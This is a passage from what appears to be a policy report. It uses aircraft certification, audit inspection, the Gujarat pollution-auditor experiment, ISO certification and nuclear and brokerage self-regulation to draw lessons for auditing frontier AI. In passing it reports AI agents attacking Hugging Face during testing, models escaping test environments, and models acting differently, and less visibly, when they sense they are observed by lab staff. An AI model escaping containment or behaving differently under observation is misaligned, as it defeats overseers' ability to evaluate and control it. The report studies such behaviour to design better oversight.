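In 2015, one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both crashes later involved these same problems. Boeing hadn't properly addressed the concerns, and the representative hadn't passed them on to the FAA.

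Information about MCAS also got lost inside the FAA, where the offices certifying it communicated poorly. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing was relying on pilots to handle any malfunction, but most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request about the manual.

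Boeing's staff were also under pressure to finish on time. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Of the FAA's representatives who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many of them changed a decision as a result, but fear for their careers makes inspectors a poor safeguard even if they usually resist the pressure.

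Boeing's delegated staff noticed the danger, which an FAA engineer who knew the aircraft less well might have missed. But their warnings stayed inside Boeing, where they were no use to the FAA. The committee instead favours the simplest explanation for all this, that the FAA delegated too much, as did 43% of respondents in a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff.

Braithwaite's rule that a compliance director must tell the regulator when management overrules a warning would have helped only if management had formally overruled one. The concerns from 2016 seem to have gone unresolved rather than been overruled. Under a stronger rule, any concern about a potentially fatal fault would go to the regulator if the company hadn't resolved it by a fixed date. Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages, and such a rule might have brought the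 messages to outside attention in time.

### An aircraft that followed the rules

A compliance audit probably would have missed most of this. The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee acknowledges that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules, and that Boeing had no duty to share the test pilot's result. It argues that the rules themselves need repair if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months.

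Even after the crashes, the FAA had trouble getting independent evidence. While it was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, its staff ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Changing the organisation chart

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which directed the FAA to pay more attention to how pilots interact with an aircraft's systems, to require manufacturers to manage safety systematically, and to convene an expert panel on companies with an ODA for airliners. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*,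 in February 2024.

By then Boeing had separated the management of its unit from the design engineers and business divisions. The panel thought this was an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against unit members through their salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who had power over a unit member's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA.

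The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working, but Boeing provided none. The panel therefore relied heavily on interviews with employees, some of whom Boeing's lawyers had briefed beforehand. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made employees more guarded, so the criticisms employees still made deserve some weight.

The FAA was also part of the problem. FAA staff told the panel that their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. If a unit member takes an unpopular position and the regulator's managers then side with the company, other members will learn to keep quiet.

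The House committee wanted unit members to share much more with the FAA. The panel, however, heard that FAA staff were already asking them about suppliers and other matters outside their delegated work, and recommended stopping this because it turned unit members into informants on their employer. The two positions are compatible if unit members have to report serious concerns about any system they review, and the FAA sends its other questions to the company.

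An AI developer could copy the better parts of this arrangement, for example by barring the managers responsible for launching a model from deciding the pay, promotion or dismissal of the people who test it. That would be worth doing, but many AI employees also own shares in their employer. A tester whose shares would lose value if a launch slipped has a reason to approve the model, whoever their supervisor is. Paying safety staff in cash, or in shares they can't sell for many years, would reduce this conflict of interest.

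### Safety management on paper

The 2020 law also required manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS), a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, controlling them and checking whether the controls work. This is a form of management-based regulation. Boeing told the FAA in 2009 that it expected the benefits of a formal SMS to be "small" and preferred voluntary adoption. In a 2015 settlement with the agency, Boeing promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted the system for the company's commercial aircraft division in 2020. In January 2023, the FAA proposed the rule that would make an SMS mandatory. After the panel reported, the Senate Commerce Committee said the agency expected to finalize the rule in June 2024.

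Boeing's experience suggests the rule will achieve little unless the FAA examines how companies carry it out. Boeing's written procedures matched international and FAA standards, but the FAA's panel found that many employees didn't know what the system was for or what they were supposed to do. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but didn't measure whether they had learned anything. Employees also doubted that the confidential reporting system was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers, who didn't consistently record them.

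Executives had only a weak financial incentive to fix this, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their 2022 annual bonus. The panel also doubted that the FAA could oversee manufacturers' systems effectively. The FAA said in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (September 2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking Boeing's progress on them.

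### Taking powers away and giving them back

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults, but it never cancelled Boeing's whole ODA. Removing one function at a time is easier to use as a penalty than cutting a hospital off from Medicare, because the company can keep operating while the regulator does that work itself.

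Officials tried to return some of these powers in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based the 787 decision on just three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

The next attempt was more careful. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Based on eight months of data, the FAA reported comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA still inspects and audits production (FAA, 2026).

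Alternating weeks is a clever test of delegation because the same factory builds the aircraft throughout. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient than the FAA's, the difference could have shown up in the findings. However, the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, and Boeing knew the agency was comparing the results. Regulators could run a similar test in AI by having a developer's staff and outside assessors judge randomly chosen versions of the same model, then comparing how many faults each group missed.

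The comparison is also no evidence that Boeing can be trusted with design decisions. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. MCAS was a design fault, so even a 737 MAX that matched its approved design had it.

### Could the FAA do the work itself?

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few people to certify aircraft without it. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. World of Aviation reports that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees at the time of the inspector general's 2021 audit. Boeing's unit had over 1,000 members in 2024, more than 20 times as many. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* cites a GAO finding that manufacturers do more than 90% of certification work.

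Much of that work is routine. When the FAA created the programme, it argued in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) that delegation would let it concentrate on the most safety-critical matters. This only works if the agency can tell which matters those are. With MCAS it couldn't, largely because Boeing had described the system as a minor addition. The regulator therefore needs enough experts of its own to decide what to delegate without relying only on the company's description.

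The safety record also gives delegation some support. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA used it, and even the House committee called the two crashes extraordinary in light of those advances. That makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless. But better engines, pilot training and air traffic control probably account for some of the improvement, so the record can't show that delegation made flying safer.

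A government that delegated AI safety findings today would take a bigger risk than it does with aircraft. Boeing's unit members apply detailed federal rules, developed over decades, about what an aircraft must withstand. Without comparable rules, an AI developer's staff who had to decide whether a model's safeguards were "adequate" would in effect be setting the public standard as well as applying it.

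### When an approval goes out of date

A type certificate covers a specific design, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds must match that design until a change is approved. For example, the 737 MAX's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. Because it was part of the approved design, the FAA's acting administrator could state that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with a working alert.

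Even in aviation, a series of approved changes can create safety problems. The 737 MAX was the 12th variant of the original 737. Boeing persuaded the FAA that installing a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical and too expensive, though such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness, because it lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is close enough to an earlier one.

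AI models change much faster than aircraft, and with less formal process. Suppose that in January an assessor approves a model that its developer, Tallow, offers as a chatbot without internet access. In February Tallow retrains the model, in March it lets the model browse the web and run code, and in April it sets hundreds of copies to work together on internal research. The model may have the same name throughout, but the January approval is little help in judging what the copies might do in April.

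If Tallow produced a new version every two weeks and an assessment took six weeks, the assessor's report would be three versions out of date when it arrived. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could wait six months between reports, and Tallow would produce 13 versions in that time.

Approval before release can also come too late for AI. An airliner doesn't carry paying passengers until it has its certificates, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Overseers would need to approve training and internal use as well, at least for the most capable models.

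An approval could specify the model version, its tools and permissions, and the monitoring that must be running. It could also list changes that would end the approval, such as gaining internet access or scoring much higher on a test of dangerous skills. If every minor update ended the approval, assessors would have no time for the important ones. But each new version should be compared with the last one that outsiders fully assessed, not just the version before it, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

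## Company accounts and factory emissions: who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

Members of Boeing's unit check their own employer's designs. American law instead requires a listed company to hire an outside accounting firm to audit its accounts. The company still pays that firm, so a separate board has inspected the auditors since 2002. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired and paid their own auditors, until researchers ran an experiment to test the effect of having someone else choose and pay them.

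### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a critical opinion could have cost the firm both. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The system now has four parts:

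1. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises them. They settle, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue.
2. Management prepares the accounts and reports every year on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control might stop the person who approves a payment from also sending it. Management can't call the controls effective if it finds a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error getting into the accounts.
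3. An outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls.
4. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created and the SEC oversees, checks the auditor. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them, as Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) explains.

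The Act also made a committee of independent directors, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. These changes weaken the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the company still pays the auditor.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have 100 or more listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes two parallel reviews. In one, inspectors examine the whole firm, including its leadership, training and pay. In the other, they examine individual audits in detail, about 60 a year at each of the Big Four firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

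The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed the opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. For the Big Four together, the rate was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

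Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky and pick only some at random, so these figures are not failure rates for all audits. Suppose a firm carries out 200 risky audits, of which 20% are deficient, and 800 ordinary ones, of which 5% are. Overall, 8% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors examine 50 of the risky audits and 10 of the ordinary ones, they should expect about 17.5% of the audits they examine to be deficient. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid this confusion by reporting results for its random sample separately.

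Accounts can be correct even when the audit is deficient. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, counted only one restatement (a formal correction of published accounts) linked to the 312 audits that inspectors examined at the six largest firms. But an auditor who gathers too little evidence may miss the errors that would lead to a restatement.

Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that inspection improves audits, since firms may just be learning what inspectors look for. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found better evidence in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, had kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who didn't. Those who faced it warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material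 weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups hadn't differed in these ways before inspections began. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but the timing suggests that the threat of inspection made auditors more careful.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The sharp improvement in 2025 could mean that the Big Four's audits got better, that the PCAOB got more lenient, or that its inspectors picked easier audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on an improvement that large. If earlier trends had continued, the deficiency rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%, instead of the actual 8%. The article puts the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation can't show whether the auditors, the inspectors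 or the choice of audits caused it.

The dates of the reports also look odd. All four reports on the 2024 inspections had the same date, but the PCAOB dated this year's reports on Deloitte and KPMG 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report with the board, and 30 more to ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms may have got findings removed this way, but calls this speculation.

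The law keeps these challenges confidential, so the public can't compare the draft with the final version. The PCAOB (2026) did update one published report this year because of an SEC decision. An overseer of AI auditors could at least publish how many findings it dropped after an objection, and why.

The board has also been under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog calls on Congress to ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of decisions about their old firms.

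The board also cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions had already fallen from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties by half to about $17.6 million.

Logothetis wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at each firm's system of quality control. The plan relies on a rule that requires firms to design quality control procedures and report on them every year, and the SEC approved changes to that rule on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A sensible argument for the shift is that a firm's system affects all its audits, while inspectors can read only about 60. But Boeing's safety management system met the written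 standards even though many employees didn't know what it was for. Inspectors still need to read plenty of individual audits to find out whether a firm's system works.

One of the PCAOB's rules would be worth copying for AI. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September it published the criticisms from two firms' reports (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a chance to improve without embarrassment, but they can't ignore the criticism indefinitely. Twelve months would be far too long for a fault in an AI model, and a few weeks might be more suitable.

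### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The formal safeguards looked strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each to 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

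Factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Over two years, 240 plants stayed under the old system, while 233 randomly chosen plants came under new rules:

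- **Assignment:** The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
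- **Incentive pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The score was the mean of two averages, one of the gaps for water and one of the gaps for air. A score of zero meant the auditor and the back-checkers agreed on average. A negative score meant the auditor had reported less pollution than the back-checkers found.

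Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare how honest auditors were under each arrangement.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audits and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
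| Readings of dust and soot that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of dust and soot that back-checkers found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The new rules stopped most but not all of this false reporting.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants six months after the last audits. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

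The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. This is a concern for the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could release its model despite an honest and damning report from its IVO.

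### What the experiment can't separate

Because the researchers chose plants at random, they can be fairly confident that the new rules as a package caused these changes. They can't tell how much came from assignment, central payment or back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three from the start. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

Incentive pay started a year later, and reported pollution at plants under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that auditors had become more honest. But the researchers didn't randomise this change, so the estimate is valid only if nothing else changed auditors' reports at the same time.

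The improvement wasn't simply due to better firms volunteering for the new system. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks their results. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it.

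The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The results might fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Applying this to AI auditors

Central payment would be the easiest of the four rules to adopt for AI. A regulator could collect a fee from each large developer and use it to pay the auditors, whereas California lets developers pay their assessors directly. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before the industry got much bigger.

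Limiting how much an auditor earns from one client would be harder. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, and an auditor that worked only for five of them and charged each the same would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Central payment would make the limit less important, particularly if developers couldn't choose their auditors.

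Random assignment needs some adjustment. There are few AI auditors, and a purely random choice might send a team with no biologists to examine biological risks. An auditor also takes time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex businesses, so a regulator could choose randomly among qualified auditors and keep each one with the same developer for two or three years.

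Auditors on long assignments risk becoming friends with the people they audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors alongside a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Paying auditors from a central fund would not reduce this risk, but back-checks by a team that has never worked at the developer could reveal whether the regular auditors had become too sympathetic.

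### How much confidence an AI audit can give

Very cheap audits were a sign of trouble in Gujarat. To spot an AI audit that is too cheap, a regulator needs to know what a proper one involves. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are a useful starting point, though their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of one system and turn off some safeguards; sees a few internal documents and interviews key staff | Can find glaring problems in that system, but takes much of what the company says on trust | $300,000–$600,000 |
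| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Deeper access to one or more systems, samples of training and testing records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas it examines, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Can catch most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Several million dollars a year |
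| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, records that reveal tampering, checks on the computer chips, and unannounced inspections | Holds up even if a well-funded company is trying hard to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

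If governments adopted these levels, legislators could specify which one an audit must meet. The Illinois law requires an audit but doesn't set a level, so one developer might hire a team for three weeks and another for a year. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, far less time than a typical level 1 audit takes. Auditors also need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none. He thinks they mainly need access to people.

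### A PCAOB for AI

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would set standards, inspect auditors, track the market and fine those who seriously violated its standards. It could pay more than the government, which would help it recruit people AI companies also want to hire. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

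The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would also need protection from politicians. The SEC could change most of the board's membership and cut its budget within about a year. Brundage and colleagues propose several sources of funding, many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing members. This would make it harder for one government to weaken the overseer, but the governments could take years to agree on it. A simpler first step would be to fix the overseer's funding in law, stagger its members' terms, and allow their removal only for misconduct.

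### What an ISO certificate shows

Developers can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and audit itself. Certification usually works as follows:

1. The company decides which of its products and activities the certificate will cover, and hires a certifier.
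2. The certifier reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow them.
3. If the company passes, it gets a certificate for three years, and the certifier makes a shorter check every year.
4. If the certifier is accredited, a national accreditation body has checked its competence and impartiality and watched some of its audits. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for certifiers of AI management.

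Accredited certifiers may not sell advice on the management systems they certify, a stricter rule than the one CMS proposed for hospital accreditors. But accreditation is usually voluntary, so a buyer should check whether the certifier is accredited.

Such a certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI and that the certifier found staff following it, but not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, and the certifier doesn't have to test the model. Tallow could get a certificate while relying on its 200 written questions about viruses, as long as it had assessed the risk and documented its choice. Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025, and its models still got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The certificate didn't guarantee that a model would stay inside a test environment, so these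 incidents don't mean the certifier made a mistake.

Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. She points to a new service for AI agents that combines an established audit of a company's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Repeated testing brings the assessment closer to the product people use, but buyers still need to know what the tests cover, which a certificate rarely has room to explain.

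The British government's plan for AI assurance, published in September 2025, starts with the people who do the assessing. It brings together professional bodies and other organisations to write a code of ethics and define the skills assessors need. A professional certification or registration scheme could follow. The plan also includes £11 million for new ways of assessing AI. Training assessors first is sensible while technical standards are immature, but it could leave Britain with qualified assessors without an agreed test to apply.

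### When the model knows who is asking

Two honest accountants can disagree about what an office building is worth. But they work from the same written rules, and a PCAOB inspector can compare an auditor's evidence with a standard that existed before the audit began. Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI auditing has no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria. Two competent teams could therefore run the same biological test correctly and still disagree about whether it measures danger.

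This limits how much the Gujarat method can achieve. Back-checks worked there because the auditor and the engineering college used the same standard procedures, which measured pollution reasonably well. In AI, back-checks would catch an auditor who lied about a result, but not one who honestly reported a meaningless result. Regulators could look for meaningless results by giving two teams the same evidence, letting each choose its own methods, and publishing how often their conclusions differ.

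AI models may also react to the auditor. Somebody has to decide to run a factory's filters harder on the day of a visit, but a model may change its behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them. Its researchers changed only the apparent identity of the person asking. The average effects were small, but models that thought they were talking to an AI lab's employees gave more cautious answers and longer, more critical reasoning. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so this behaviour is harder to spot.

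Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. His objection is a good reason to keep testing models before release, but auditors could use real conversations to check whether the tests were realistic. If a model refused dangerous requests in 99% of tests but only 90% of similar real conversations, the auditor would know not to trust the test result. An AI back-check should therefore include requests that look as if they come from ordinary users, and the developer shouldn't know which ones they are.

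## Nuclear plants and stockbrokers: industry bodies under a public regulator

American nuclear operators and stockbroking firms pay for and help run the bodies that oversee them, whereas audit firms have no vote on the board that inspects them. Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and stockbroking firms have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). If either body fails, a public regulator can still act. In 2026 several AI executives proposed a similar body for frontier AI developers, and most of them had FINRA in mind.

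### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already regulated such plants in great detail. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought this was part of the problem, because the "vast body of regulations" tended to focus the industry's attention narrowly on meeting them. Later that year, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to aim higher than the legal minimum.

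INPO is a non-profit that runs on its members' dues. All 26 American nuclear utilities belonged to it by 2015, according to Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. (James Ellis, a retired admiral, used to run INPO.) It puts pressure on its members in several ways:

- **Peer inspections:** A team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities visits each plant. The industry helps to develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.
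- **Confidential grades:** INPO gives the plant a numerical grade and briefs the utility's chief executive in person, but doesn't publish the results.
- **Rankings:** Every year, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
- **Insurance:** INPO's assessments affect what a plant pays for insurance. A plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get any, according to Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the NRC.

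INPO also accredits the training of plant staff, which Ellis lists as a way of sharing the NRC's burden. The arrangement resembles deemed status for hospitals, but it covers only training, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

Confidentiality probably makes the inspections franker, because a utility has less reason to argue over the wording of a report that won't be made public. But people who live near a plant can't find out whether it came last in the ranking, or whether its owner did anything about it.

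### Hostages of each other

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, explains why utilities accepted this. Their leaders came to believe that an accident at the worst plant would turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole and could ruin even the best-run utility. They therefore had good reason to care how other utilities ran their plants, and a chief executive at the bottom of the ranking had to meet face to face with the peers whose businesses he was endangering.

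Nuclear liability law gives plant operators a more direct financial interest in each other's safety. Private insurers offer a plant only about $500 million of cover. If an accident does more damage than that, the Price-Anderson Act requires operators across the industry to contribute, so Devanney describes them as each other's insurers.

Ellis sums up the plants' improvement as "63/92" and "7/0". These figures appear to mean that the typical plant's capability factor, the percentage of its maximum output that it was able to produce, rose from 63% to 92%, and that its automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to zero. From 2007 to 2014, the median capability factor stayed between about 91% and 92%.

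It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers have no plants outside INPO for comparison. The government also brought in more regulations and enforced them more strictly after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Utilities had a commercial motive too, because a reactor with a capability factor of 92% can produce 46% more electricity than the same reactor at 63%. INPO could help settle the question by giving researchers its old grades, so they could check whether low grades predicted later trouble.

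A high capability factor can also hide safety problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding in the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. A few months earlier, the NRC had let the operator postpone an inspection, which kept the plant running and its output high.

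Davis-Besse's operator had as much to lose from a nuclear accident as anyone, but each extra week of operation probably looked safe. Knowing that one company's accident would hurt them all makes operators careful only about the dangers they recognise.

The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers. The national commission on the disaster thought chief executives should put pressure on their peers, but it concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that offshore companies would not reduce the risk of accidents adequately without effective government oversight. It also concluded that the government could not do the whole job alone. BP, which operated the well, had reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But it had measured slips and sprains more carefully than the state of its equipment, and an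 explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in the same period.

### How FINRA works

Stockbrokers compete for the same customers, so a firm may even benefit when a rival is disgraced. FINRA therefore relies on compulsion. More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to it because they can't trade securities otherwise.

This arrangement is called supervised self-regulation, which means that an industry body writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency that can overrule it. The agency in this case is the SEC, which also oversees the PCAOB. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes the process:

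1. FINRA drafts a rule. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major ones need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.
2. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate possible violations.
3. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it.
4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

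FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

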